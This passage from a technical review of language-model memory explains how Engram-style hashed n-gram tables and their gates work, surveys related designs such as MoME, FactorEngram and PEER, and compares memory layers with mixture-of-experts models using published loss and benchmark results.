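   g(t, n) = (x′(t−n+1), …, x′(t))

   Engram-27B uses n = 2 and n = 3, so at "Wales" it forms "of wales" and "princess of wales".

3. **Hash each n-gram eight times.** Each length has eight hash heads, and each head k has its own hash function φ and its own table E, with a prime number of rows (about 2.26 million):

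   e(t, n, k) = row φₙ,ₖ(g(t, n)) of table Eₙ,ₖ

The functions scramble the token numbers using multiplication and XOR, an operation on individual bits. Two lengths with eight heads each give 16 rows, eight for "of wales" and eight for "princess of wales".

4. **Concatenate the rows.** Each row has 80 numbers, so the 16 rows form one vector eₜ of 1,280 numbers.

5. **Compute a key and a value.** Two trained matrices convert the retrieved vector to the width of the hidden state:

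   kₜ = W_K eₜ and vₜ = W_V eₜ

6. **Compute the gate.** The module compares the key with the current hidden state hₜ, which has d numbers:

   αₜ = σ( norm(hₜ)·norm(kₜ) / √d )

Here norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gated value is αₜvₜ.

7. **Add the result to the residual stream.** A short convolution first mixes in the gated values from 3, 6 and 9 tokens earlier. The module then adds its output to the hidden state, before the layer's attention and experts run.

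The second module repeats the process with its own tables. Together they read 32 rows, or 2,560 numbers, for each token.

"Prince of Wales" shares the eight "of wales" rows with this example but has its own eight rows for the three-token phrase. The rows for "Princess of Wales" can supply the royal title, which a model without such a table has to assemble over several layers. They can't single out Diana, because her name is four tokens back and the model reads the same rows for Catherine, the present princess. The model still needs attention to get from the title to the person.

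The models in this work split the residual stream into four parallel branches, which complicates step 6. All the branches share the tables and the value matrix, but each has its own key matrix and therefore its own gate. Engram-27B has two modules, so each token has eight gates. Cheng and colleagues plotted gate values over sample sentences and found high values at the ends of "Alexander the Great", "By the way" and "Princess of Wales", and at the ends of Chinese idioms and historical names. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks in the plots, because the team displayed the gates that best matched this pattern and notes that some branches show no interpretable pattern.

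### What collisions do

After merging, the vocabulary has about 99,000 entries, which makes 9.8 billion possible pairs. A table has 2.26 million rows, so each row is shared by more than 4,000 pairs on average. For triples, the average is over 400 million, although the vast majority of triples never occur in real text. Training on one n-gram changes its row for every other n-gram that shares it.

The eight heads reduce the damage from collisions. If "of wales" shares a row with an unrelated pair in the first table, the two have about a one in 2.26 million chance of also colliding in the second. So the combination of eight rows is almost always unique, although other n-grams also use nearly every row in it. The information that training stores for "of wales" is common to all eight rows, while the interference in each row comes from a different set of n-grams, so the value matrix can learn to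 favour the common part.

The gate gives some further protection. If the retrieved vector clashes with the context, the dot product in step 6 is negative and the gate moves towards zero. But a key that is unrelated to the hidden state gives a dot product near zero and a gate near one half, which only partly suppresses the vector. Each branch also has only one gate for all 16 rows, so it can't discard a corrupted row and keep the rest.

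One experiment suggests that collisions matter less than one might expect. *Let the Gate Decide* summarizes *Engram-Nine*, a variant by Tao Lin that reserves rows for the most frequent n-grams so that they never collide. This did not improve loss at an equal number of parameters. The model was small and was trained on only 82 million tokens, so the result may not hold for larger models.

*Let the Gate Decide* also measured gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger model with Engram tables. For the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". In a sample of 115 million tokens, the pair ending at "The" had occurred about half a million times, and those ending at the tokens of "Pianoplayers" at most 15 times. Rarer n-grams tended to have larger gates in every layer and kind of text the team examined.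 This makes sense if the main network can handle common phrases alone and needs the table mostly for unusual names.

The strength of the gates also depends on context. The model read the same row for "a good" in "key to a good holiday" and in "there is a good and clear reason", but the total strength of the gates (the sum of their squares over the four branches) was 57 times as high in the first phrase.

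### Placement and components

Cheng and colleagues tested the position of the module in a 12-layer MoE model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Without a memory it reached a validation loss of 1.808. They then added 1.6 billion parameters as a single Engram module and tried each layer in turn. Layer 2 was best, with a loss of 1.770. Layer 1 was worse, and so were the deeper layers, increasingly so towards the top. (The module made the model larger, so the improvement over 1.808 does not come from a matched comparison.)

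Lample and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for their memory layer, which worked best near the top. The difference probably comes from the addressing. A memory layer needs a well-developed hidden state to find the right slots, whereas Engram needs one only for the gate. Adding Engram's vectors earlier means fewer layers have to assemble phrases, but at layer 1 attention has not yet brought in any context for the gate to use. One round of attention seems to be enough to supply that context.

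Splitting the same 1.6 billion parameters between modules at layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768. The split gives the model one early lookup and a later one whose gate can use more context. The gain of 0.002 is small compared with the 0.038 from the single module, but smaller modules at separate depths are also easier to distribute over hardware.

The team removed one component at a time from the two-module version, keeping the size of the memory constant. Removing the separate gates for the branches, the gating as a whole, or the merging of tokens hurt performance most, while removing the convolution made hardly any difference. Merging mattered this much even though it is only a fixed list that maps tokens to their plain forms. Without it, "Princess of Wales" in a headline and in running text might select different rows, and training would have to store the phrase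 in each.

Adding 4-grams made the loss slightly worse. Cheng and colleagues suggest that in a table of this size, 4-grams take capacity from shorter phrases, which occur more often. They leave open whether longer n-grams would help in a larger table.

### Tables in released models

DeepSeek tried that in its own product, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026. The model has 34 times as many table parameters as Engram-27B and includes 4-grams. Each of its 48 tables has about 16 million rows. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes the other large released model of this kind, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It is an MoE model with 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active per token, plus 51 billion in n-gram tables.

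| Model | Table parameters | Modules at layers | N-gram lengths | Rows read per token | Numbers per row | Merges tokens | Convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram-27B | 5.7 billion | 2 and 15 | 2, 3 | 32 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 196 billion | 2 and 15 | 2, 3, 4 | 48 | 256 | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 billion | 2 | 2, 3 | 16 | 160 | No | Yes |

(*Let the Gate Decide*, which gives the details for Qwen, calls its module a per-layer embedding. It is an n-gram table with a gate, much closer to Engram than to Gemma's design.)

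DeepSeek dropped the convolution because, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the gain did not justify the extra complexity in its serving software, which fits the earlier ablation. Qwen kept the convolution but dropped token merging, which had been one of the three most valuable components. Both models take a square root of the gate's score, keeping its sign, before applying the sigmoid. This makes the gate more sensitive to weak matches and less sensitive to strong ones.

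DeepSeek put the modules at layers 2 and 15 of 40 partly to even out memory use across the groups of machines that train different parts of the network. Qwen uses only layer 2, the best position for a single module in Cheng and colleagues' test.

Rows of an n-gram table get few updates, like the slots of a memory layer, because most phrases are rare. To compensate, Engram-27B trains these rows at five times the learning rate of its other weights. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the team also changed the training algorithm. The standard algorithm, Adam, stores two extra numbers for each parameter, which takes a lot of memory with 196 billion parameters, so the team replaced it with one that stores a single extra number. The replacement also rescales each update so that all the rows it changes move by about the same amount, as do all the columns. When the row for a rare name is updated, it therefore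 moves about as far as the row for a common phrase. The team reports that the new algorithm works better than Adam and uses less memory.

Bigger tables lower loss more reliably than they improve benchmark accuracy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, loss fell steadily as they enlarged the tables from about 260,000 slots to 10 million. The Qwen team also found that more n-gram entries always lowered the loss, but accuracy on benchmarks levelled off. With the number of parameters fixed, the setting with the lowest loss did not have the highest accuracy. Perhaps the extra rows mostly store phrases that help predict ordinary text but are relevant to few benchmark questions.

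### Paraphrases, ambiguous names and pictures

"Princess Diana", "Diana, Princess of Wales" and "Lady Di" refer to one person, but each ends in different tokens and so selects different rows. Training therefore has to store the table's information about Diana separately for each name. Merging tokens doesn't help, because it only combines variant spellings of a single token. A description that avoids the name, such as "the mother of Prince William", selects rows for "prince william" and none for Diana.

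Engram has no rows for single tokens, which is a problem for short names. If a tokenizer keeps "Frankenstein" whole, then "wrote Frankenstein" and "of Frankenstein" have no n-gram in common, and the table has to learn the association with Mary Shelley separately for each common preceding word. A title split into three tokens is easier to learn, because its last two tokens form the same pair wherever the title appears.

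The reverse problem occurs when one name has several meanings. "The bank" selects the same rows whether the text is about money or rivers, so those rows have to hold information for both meanings. The gate can scale down the whole vector but can't pick out the part that fits the context. Later layers can still separate the meanings, as they do with ordinary embeddings, but this is part of the work the table was meant to save them.

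Images have no text tokens. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a Google model that converts text, images and video into vectors for search. The model derives from the Gemma family, but the team removed the per-layer table and kept only a projection of the main embedding, which also exists for images. In a test on an intermediate version, this change raised scores in all three categories, including by 0.69 points on video and 0.61 on visual documents. The gains are small, and the change does not seem necessary for every model that handles images, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also takes images and has the largest tables of all.

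### Letting the hidden state back in

Three designs from 2026 try to restore some sensitivity to context. They do so at different points in the lookup.

*Lngram v2* (Zheng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) computes addresses from the model's hidden state instead of directly from the text. A trained matrix converts the hidden state into a set of scores, and each score becomes a bit, 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A group of bits forms a code, so a four-bit group has 16 possible values. The module combines the codes at neighbouring positions into n-grams, as if they were tokens. Two four-bit codes have only 256 combinations, so each combination has its own table row and the module needs no hash function. It runs many such groups, called routes, in parallel (64 in one test model). Different words can share an address if the model represents them similarly, and image positions get addresses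 too.

This brings back the training problems of memory layers. If a bit is nearly always 1, the module almost never reads the rows that require a 0. Training therefore sets each threshold at the median score from the previous step, so about half the tokens should fall on each side. In a small model, this raised the variety of codes at layer 2 from 1.7 to 2.6 bits, out of a possible 4. The other problem is that a hard yes-or-no choice passes no error signal back. To estimate one, the module also looks up the row it would have read with a given bit flipped, and training adjusts that bit's score according to which row would have reduced the loss.

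The codes capture some meaning. In a large multimodal model, one code occurred with 820 mentions of artworks, compared with 279 expected from the wording and position. But the effects on paraphrase and ambiguity are slight. Synonyms had the same code more often than related words with different meanings, but only by 3.1 percentage points in English and 3.8 in Chinese. An n-gram address matches only if every code in it matches. On questions about which sense of a word a sentence used, the memory improved the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by less than 2%. A 30-billion-parameter model with the module averaged 79.7 on ten vision and language benchmarks, compared with 78.2 for the same model without it. The baseline received no extra parameters to compensate, so some of that gain may come from size.

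*MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) keeps a fixed row for each token but gives each row several slots. A small trained network uses the hidden state to score the M slots in the current token's row, and the model reads the K highest-scoring ones. The row for "python" can therefore store the programming language and the snake in separate slots, and the team found that the model selects different slots for an ambiguous word depending on its meaning. The model adds the result of this read to the values that attention uses. *MoME* can also put similar tokens such as "cat" and "cats" in one row and use the saved space for more slots.

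The team compared this design with a table of the same size that always returns a fixed vector for each token, which makes the test fairly clean. The base model had 135 million parameters and the memory had 151 million. The team measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Design | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.8785 |
| Table of token pairs | 0.8636 |
| Fixed vectors for each token | 0.8633 |
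| MoME | 0.8621 |
| MoME, four similar tokens to a row | 0.8610 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from having a table. Choosing slots by context adds 0.0012, and grouping tokens adds about as much again. So ambiguity seems to be a real but minor problem, at least for average loss in a very small model. (The table of token pairs is a plain one, without Engram's gate and multiple heads.)

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FactorEngram*, keep Engram's fixed addresses and change what the rows contain. In Engram, n-grams share parameters only when they happen to collide, which has nothing to do with their meaning. In FactorEngram, every n-gram shares a trained dictionary of vectors d₁, d₂ and so on, and the rows hold only coefficients z, which specify how much of each dictionary vector the n-gram needs. The context then gates each vector individually:

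output = α₁z₁d₁ + α₂z₂d₂ + … with αⱼ = σ(dⱼ·q / √d)

where q is a query computed from the hidden state. For "the bank", the model could in principle keep the vectors to do with finance and suppress those to do with rivers. A penalty in training pushes most coefficients towards zero so that each phrase uses only a few dictionary vectors. The design also adds rows for single tokens, which should help with names like "Frankenstein". The team places its modules in the middle of the network, at layers 10 and 12, where the hidden state contains more context to gate with.

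With a 340-million-parameter base, FactorEngram did best on Wikipedia text, with a perplexity of 21.3, compared with 22.3 for the team's own reproduction of Engram and 23.2 for a plain transformer. With a 1-billion-parameter base trained on four times as much text, all three had a perplexity of about 15.6, and their average accuracy on downstream tasks was within 0.2 points. Only tests of finding a planted sentence in a long text still showed a clear difference. On the hardest of these, FactorEngram found 44.2% of the sentences, the plain transformer 25.7% and Engram 16.6%. The larger-scale results also raise doubts about Engram, since its tables added 2 billion parameters to a dense model but barely changed its perplexity or downstream accuracy.

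## Mixture-of-experts as a form of memory

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the two large released models with n-gram tables, are also mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Both have far more parameters in the main network than in the tables, and most of the main network's parameters belong to experts, which are small feed-forward networks. Like the tables, the experts store information learned in training, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. So these models may have a large memory even without the tables.

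### How an MoE layer works

The router of an MoE layer is a trained matrix W with one column for each of the n experts. Multiplying the hidden state x by W gives every expert a score:

s = xW

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights g with a softmax. It then runs the chosen experts E on x and adds up their weighted outputs:

y = g₁E₁(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)

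It does no work in the other experts.

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Only those experts then get training, which makes the router favour them even more. Memory layers have the same problem with slots. The usual remedy is a balance loss:

penalty = α · n · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α is a small constant. With four experts and one expert per token, the part after α equals 1 when use is perfectly even and 4 when everything goes to one expert. DeepSeek also adds a bias to each expert's score and adjusts it after every training step to steer tokens away from busy experts.

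The exact balancing settings seem to matter little. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, trained more than 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion parameters, and most of the balancing settings they tried gave about the same quality. The clearest exception was a large bias adjustment with 512 or more experts. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert can accept in a batch. Excess tokens skip the layer, which in memory terms is a lookup that returns nothing. Removing the limit gave a small but consistent gain.

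### The argument that experts are memory

The first of the argument's three premises is that the slots of a feed-forward layer store associations. The evidence from Geva and colleagues supports this premise better for keys than for values.

The second premise is that an expert, being a small feed-forward layer, is a block of such slots. An expert of width m has m of them. (People who work on MoE models usually call one of these slots a neuron.)

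The third premise is that the router supplies an address. An expert's score is the dot product of x with one column of W, so that column acts as a key for the whole block. An MoE layer therefore looks up memory in two stages. It compares x first with the n block keys, then with every slot key inside the k chosen blocks.

Zhoubian and colleagues take this view in their survey, calling each expert a "persistent parameterized memory block" and describing routing as a way of addressing it. They leave out ordinary feed-forward weights, though they grant that these encode knowledge. By their definition, the same weights count as explicit memory once a router controls when they are used. That is defensible if memory means selective access, but it relies mostly on the third premise.

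One experiment in *Slicing and Dicing* supports the idea that experts are useful mainly as storage. Splitting a dense feed-forward layer into as many as eight parts, all kept active, and letting the model learn how to weight them made the model worse. Adding inactive experts, by contrast, kept improving it even when the total feed-forward parameters were 128 times the active ones. The benefit seems to come from the extra parameters, although these results don't show whether they hold facts or something else.

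The evidence about the router is harder to interpret. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained small models on Wikipedia text with 1,024 single-neuron experts per layer. Perplexity was 32.8 with an ordinary learned router, 35.0 with a router that used frozen random keys, and 36.0 with a fixed rule based on position. A dense model with only 12 neurons per layer, the number that most of the MoE models used per token, reached 34.5, so the extra experts contributed little even with the learned router. One would expect meaningless addresses to do more damage if the experts held separate facts, but this experiment can't show much about models in which the extra experts contribute a lot.

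### Shrinking the experts

The main objection to treating experts as memory is that a memory slot returns a stored value, whereas an expert computes a new one. Xu Owen He makes this point in *Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024) about product-key memory, whose values "cannot vary according to the inputs". Zhoubian and colleagues themselves draw a similar distinction between experts, which are transformations, and the stored entries of Engram.

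How much force this has depends on the width of the expert. A wide expert mixes thousands of value vectors in proportions that depend on x, so its output can point in almost any direction. An expert with one neuron returns

f(u·x)v

where u and v are its two trained vectors and f is the same simple function as in any feed-forward layer. The output always lies along v, and x only determines how much of it the layer adds. A slot in a memory layer returns s·v, and its score s also depends on the hidden state, through the query. At a width of one, all that remains of the objection is one extra comparison with x.

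Researchers have been moving toward smaller experts for practical reasons. In early MoE models, each expert was as large as a dense feed-forward layer. *Slicing and Dicing* varied the size of the experts while holding total and active parameters constant. With 50 million active parameters, the best experts were between a quarter and half the size of the dense layer. With 110 million, they were between an eighth and a quarter, and with 300 million, they were an eighth or less. The best size relative to the dense layer therefore shrank as models grew, but in these tests it never came close to a single neuron.

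Xu Owen He's PEER layer has 1,048,576 experts, each a single neuron. An earlier scaling law, fitted by Jakub Krajewski and others, predicted that loss falls as a model divides the same active parameters among more experts. An ordinary router can't handle a million experts, so PEER finds them with product keys. Each of its eight heads selects 16 experts, for 128 per token. In effect, the layer assembles a small feed-forward network for each token from a shared pool of neurons.

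In the tests, each design replaced one feed-forward layer in the middle of the model. The table gives the perplexity on web text of the best-performing model size for each design and training budget.

| Layer | 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 23.84 | 18.31 |
| MoE, 128 large experts | 21.41 | 17.12 |
| Product-key memory | 21.92 | 17.36 |
| PEER | 20.63 | 16.45 |

Product-key memory, which stores fixed vectors, came close to the MoE layer, and PEER beat both. Xu Owen He credits PEER's lead over product-key memory to values that respond to the input. The two designs aren't quite equivalent otherwise. Both read 256 vectors per token, but PEER stores two vectors per slot instead of one, so it has about twice the parameters. The UltraMemV2 team later found that pairs of vectors beat single values when computation and the amount of data read were equal, so comparing the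 input with an extra vector probably does help.

Ternovtsii and Bilak also saw a gain when they replaced fixed vectors with single-neuron experts. Perplexity fell from 320.6 to 306.6, but this was early in training, when the models still predicted very badly. They also argue that experts are "computational units, not lookup tables", because the vector an expert reads with and the vector it writes usually point in different directions. That difference doesn't rule out a lookup table, because an entry that links "Frankenstein" to "Shelley" also needs a key and a value that differ.

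Xu Owen He calls PEER a mixture of experts, while the UltraMemV2 team uses almost the same formula and calls the result a memory layer. At this size, the name mostly depends on which literature the designer started from.

### The arithmetic of experts and slots

With a hidden state of d numbers, an expert of width m has 2dm parameters and takes 4dm FLOPs to run. A fixed-vector slot has a value of d numbers, and scaling it and adding it to the output takes 2d FLOPs. Both use two FLOPs for each parameter read.

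In the table, d is 1,024, and every layer stores 537 million parameters, not counting search keys, and reads 8.4 million of them per token. The last column shows the FLOPs needed to score every unit against its own key of 1,024 numbers.

| Unit | Parameters per unit | Units stored | Units read per token | FLOPs on what it reads | FLOPs to score all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, width 4,096 | 8.4 million | 64 | 1 | 16.8 million | 0.13 million |
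| Expert, width 512 | 1.05 million | 512 | 8 | 16.8 million | 1.05 million |
| Expert, width 1 | 2,048 | 262,144 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 537 million |
| Fixed-vector slot | 1,024 | 524,288 | 8,192 | 16.8 million | 1,074 million |

The search takes less than 1% as much computation as the experts themselves when the experts are large, but 32 times as much when each expert is a single neuron, which is why PEER needs product keys. Real memory layers read far less than the table assumes. At this hidden size, 128 slots contain 131,072 numbers and take about 0.26 million FLOPs to add up.

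### Do experts add knowledge or reasoning?

If experts mainly act as memory, adding more of them should improve recall more than reasoning. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with experiments and two sets of theorems.

The reasoning theorems concern a network of points joined by lines, in which the model must decide whether two given points are both joined to some third point. In a one-layer transformer, attention has to pack the information about both points into a single hidden state before any expert processes it. If that vector is too short, some information is lost and no expert can recover it. The required length, which is the model's width, grows almost in proportion to the number of points, however many experts the model has. A dense model can solve the problem with a width equal to the number of points, while an MoE model with the same total parameters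 is too narrow if it has enough experts.

The lower bound shows that storage can't make up for a narrow hidden state. The proof puts no restriction on what the model does after attention, so the bound applies to a memory layer or an enormous dense feed-forward layer as much as to experts.

For memorization, the team considered n random inputs with arbitrary yes-or-no labels. A dense model needs on the order of n parameters, because there are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels and a smaller model can't represent them all. An MoE model also needs about n in total, but its router can divide the inputs evenly among K experts. The active parameters then number roughly

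n/K + Kd

where the second term is the router. With 100 million inputs and d = 1,000, the best K is about 316, which gives around 630,000 active parameters (ignoring constants and logarithms). The theorem says that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

Jelassi and colleagues trained models to memorize made-up phone books and recorded the largest one that each model could recall with over 90% accuracy. MoE models did as well as dense models with the same total parameters, even when using only 2 of 64 experts per token. One MoE model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times that many parameters. Extra experts helped little with finding shortest paths in networks of 50 points, and active parameters predicted accuracy on that task better than total parameters did.

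The same split appeared in models trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. MoE and dense models with equal total parameters scored about the same on questions about world knowledge, but the dense models did better on commonsense and mathematics benchmarks. The dense models also do much more computation per token, which may explain their lead in mathematics.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, separated these factors better. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active, on the same 125 billion tokens. Scores on TriviaQA rose steadily with more experts. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then declined, even though training loss kept falling. Coding tests showed a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning and majority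 voting over 128 answers both raised the mathematics scores, but neither removed the decline.

They attribute this partly to limited data. Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, and with a fixed amount of text, each added expert leaves less for the others to learn from. They accept that a larger training set might favour more experts for reasoning too. The line between memorization and reasoning tasks is also unclear. Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short descriptions, as memorization, and scores on it improved with more experts. Jelassi and colleagues had classed it as commonsense reasoning.

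Other results contradict the idea that experts can only memorize. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, first tuned the design of their MoE models, then compared them with dense models of the same total size and training compute. With about 20% of parameters active, the MoE models did better at predicting text and on downstream tasks. They used less computation per token, so they could process more tokens, and the team reused text to avoid needing extra data. *DECO* (2026) reports that an MoE design matched dense models of up to 1.18 billion parameters on the same number of tokens, with 20% of its routed experts active on average.

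Those models are much denser than the largest current ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses about 3% of its main network per token, and a memory layer may read one slot in several thousand. The recall results probably carry over to these sparser models, since knowledge increased with total parameters in every test. It is less clear how much their experts improve reasoning, because that seems to depend on how many are active and how much text each was trained on.

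### Chapters of slots

Tibrewal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Chapters*, combine an MoE-style router with a bank of about 262,000 trained vectors. They divide the bank into chapters of equal size. A router averages the hidden states over a whole input sequence, scores the chapters and picks the best few. Two trained matrices turn the vectors in those chapters into keys K and values V, and every token reads from them by attention:

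softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V

where q is a query computed from the token's hidden state. This is nearly the formula for an expert, f(xK)V, with a softmax in place of f. A chapter is in effect an expert that the model chooses once per sequence instead of once per token. Within the chosen chapters, attention scores every slot, much as an expert does.

After training on 9.6 billion tokens, the model had a validation loss of 2.79, compared with 2.86 for a dense model that used the same compute. That is encouraging, but the team didn't compare it with an MoE model or a product-key memory of the same size. The test may also be flawed, because if the router averages over the full sequence during evaluation, the choice of chapters can carry information about tokens the model has yet to predict.

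Choosing by sequence also makes the address coarse. The router is unlikely to pick a chapter with slots for novels if a text mentions Frankenstein only once, in a paragraph about tax law.

### What separates an expert from a slot

The clearest difference is the size of the unit the model retrieves. Choosing an expert of width 4,096 means reading all 4,096 of its neurons, or slots, whether or not they are relevant. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that experts don't match how MoE models organize what they learn. In six models, they ranked neurons by how much each contributed on texts from domains such as medicine, mathematics and code. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples from the same domain, but by only 15–24% between domains. These neurons were spread over experts that also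 served other domains. Within an expert, the top neurons for two samples from one domain overlapped far more than the choice of experts alone would explain. The specialized unit therefore seems closer to a single slot than to an expert, but the router can only fetch whole experts.

Experts and slots also differ in how much computation the hardware does with each parameter it fetches. For a single token, both use two FLOPs per parameter, but accelerators process many tokens together. If 4,096 tokens each use 8 of 64 experts, an average expert serves 512 tokens, so the accelerator can do 1,024 FLOPs with each weight it fetches. If the same tokens each read 128 of 1,048,576 slots at random, most of the slots they read serve only one token, and the accelerator does two or three FLOPs per parameter fetched. Experts therefore make good use of fast arithmetic, while the speed of reading slots depends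 mainly on how quickly the hardware can fetch data.

The source of the address also matters, but it doesn't clearly separate experts from memory. Routers and memory layers both compute the address from the hidden state, whereas an n-gram table such as Engram derives it from the text. In this respect, a memory layer is more like an MoE layer than like Engram.

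## Memory and experts compared at equal size and compute

A developer with a fixed number of parameters has to decide how many to put into experts and how many into memory slots or table rows. The usual guide is a matched comparison, in which researchers train two models on the same text with equal total parameters and FLOPs per token, so that neither wins merely because it is larger or uses more compute. Several teams have published such comparisons, and memory does well in most of them. But most of these teams were testing their own designs, and the matching conditions leave them many other choices.

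### What the matching leaves open

Researchers comparing memory with experts have the most freedom in choosing the MoE model. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li and colleagues) shows that an MoE layer uses as many FLOPs as a dense one when the number of active experts, multiplied by the size of each as a fraction of the dense layer, equals 1. A layer with eight full-size experts, one of them active, meets this condition, as does a layer with 64 experts an eighth as large, eight of them active. Both layers store the same number of parameters, but the router has eight options for each token with the large experts and more than four billion combinations with the small ones. In the paper's tests, small experts performed better, and their advantage grew with model size. A memory design that beats eight large experts might therefore lose to 64 small ones.

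The amount of data the hardware fetches can also differ. Suppose a developer replaces 16 of the 64 small experts with a table. Each token still uses eight experts, so the FLOPs hardly change. But when an accelerator processes thousands of tokens together, those tokens use nearly all the experts, so the accelerator fetches about 48 instead of about 64. With only a few tokens at a time, the saving mostly disappears.

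Equal FLOPs don't guarantee equal time either. Li and colleagues trained their small model at 1.15 million tokens per second without a memory and at 1.07 million with MoME. In the same number of hours, the model without a memory would have trained on about 7% more text. Speed can also differ after training. The model in *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the first version of the design that computes table addresses from the hidden state, processed prompts 17% faster than an MoE model of the same size but took about 7% longer to generate each token.

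Tuning can also affect these comparisons, because a new module usually comes with its own learning rate and starting values, which its developers adjust until it works well. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that amplifying the output of a model's n-gram tables was enough to lower its loss by 0.02, which is more than some of the differences between designs.

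### Memory layers against a few large experts

Berges and colleagues compared their memory layers with MoE and with PEER, the layer of single-neuron experts, at four base sizes from 134 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The memory had a million slots. For each MoE model, the team chose the smallest number of full-size experts that gave it more total parameters than the memory model. That was 16 experts at the smallest size and only four at the largest. These are the results for the largest size (PIQA tests common sense about physical objects):

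| Model | Total parameters | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| MoE, four experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| PEER | 3.6 billion | 12.3 | 42.5 | 73.3 |
| One plain memory layer | 3.4 billion | 9.8 | 39.5 | 72.3 |
| Full design, three memory layers | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |

The full design beat the MoE model by 11 points on TriviaQA. But the MoE model also scored lower than the dense model, which had well under half as many parameters. This is odd because extra experts usually improve recall, as they did on the same test in DeepSeek's models.

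Two choices probably weakened Meta's MoE model. It had only four large experts, which left the router few options, and the team changed the routing rule after training. During training, each expert picked the tokens it scored highest (a method called expert choice), so a token could go to several experts or to none. During evaluation, each token went to its single best expert. At the smaller base sizes, which had more experts, the MoE models did beat the dense ones on TriviaQA.

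PEER came much closer to the full design, trailing it by only 0.4 points on TriviaQA and 1.4 on NaturalQuestions, and it beat the single plain memory layer on both. The full design's small lead therefore probably comes from its additional layers and its gate, and fixed vectors have no clear advantage over single-neuron experts.

Huang and colleagues at ByteDance later compared Meta's design with a better MoE model, OLMoE, an open design with 64 small experts per layer, eight of them active. They trained models with 227 million active and 1.2 billion total parameters on 500 billion tokens each, then averaged their scores on nine benchmarks. OLMoE scored 54.6, ByteDance's UltraMemV2 54.4, its first UltraMem 53.8, and Meta's design 52.8. All three memory designs read 640 values per token.

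So the ranking reversed once the experts were small and numerous. But ByteDance had its own design to promote, and the nine benchmarks don't include TriviaQA or NaturalQuestions, where memory layers had shown their largest gains. A memory layer might still recall facts better than a good MoE model, but Meta's experiment is weak evidence that it does.

### UltraMemV2 against eight active experts

OLMoE averaged 62.1 points and UltraMemV2 averaged 61.8 when both had 1 billion active and 7 billion total parameters and had been trained on a trillion tokens. Their losses on held-out text differed by only 0.003.

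The larger test used Seed-MoE, ByteDance's MoE design. Huang and colleagues trained the models on 1.6 trillion tokens of general text, then on 250 billion tokens of higher-quality text, a stage they call continued training. All three models have 2.5 billion active parameters. The scores are averages over a collection of public benchmarks and a collection of harder ones.

| Model | Total parameters | Public, before continued training | Hard, before | Public, after | Hard, after |
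|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-MoE | 60 billion | 61.6 | 23.1 | 68.1 | 29.2 |
| UltraMemV2, 768 values per layer | 60 billion | 60.3 | 22.2 | 69.1 | 30.0 |
| UltraMemV2, 256 values per layer | 120 billion | 60.4 | 21.2 | 68.3 | 27.9 |

At 60 billion parameters, UltraMemV2 scored lower overall than Seed-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, before continued training and slightly higher afterwards. At first it led on public knowledge tests (75.1 to 73.1) but trailed by about three points in both mathematics and coding. After continued training it led in all three and was level on reasoning. Its loss on held-out text was lower than Seed-MoE's from the start, so loss was a poor guide to which model would score higher. The team acknowledges that UltraMemV2 learns slowly at first and needs a lot of high-quality text to catch up.

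This is good evidence of parity at 60 billion parameters. The paper's title mentions 120 billion, but the team did not train an MoE model that large. The 120-billion-parameter memory model roughly matched an MoE model half as large on the public benchmarks and did worse on the hard ones.

The team concludes from the two memory models that active slots matter more than total slots, but the losses complicate this a little. On held-out text, the 120-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the other after the first stage (1.835 against 1.855) but a higher loss after continued training (1.803 against 1.770), even though its training loss stayed lower throughout. Perhaps the bigger memory learned more details specific to its training text. Both the storage and the number of values changed between these models, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A model with 60 billion parameters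 and 256 values would have helped to separate them.

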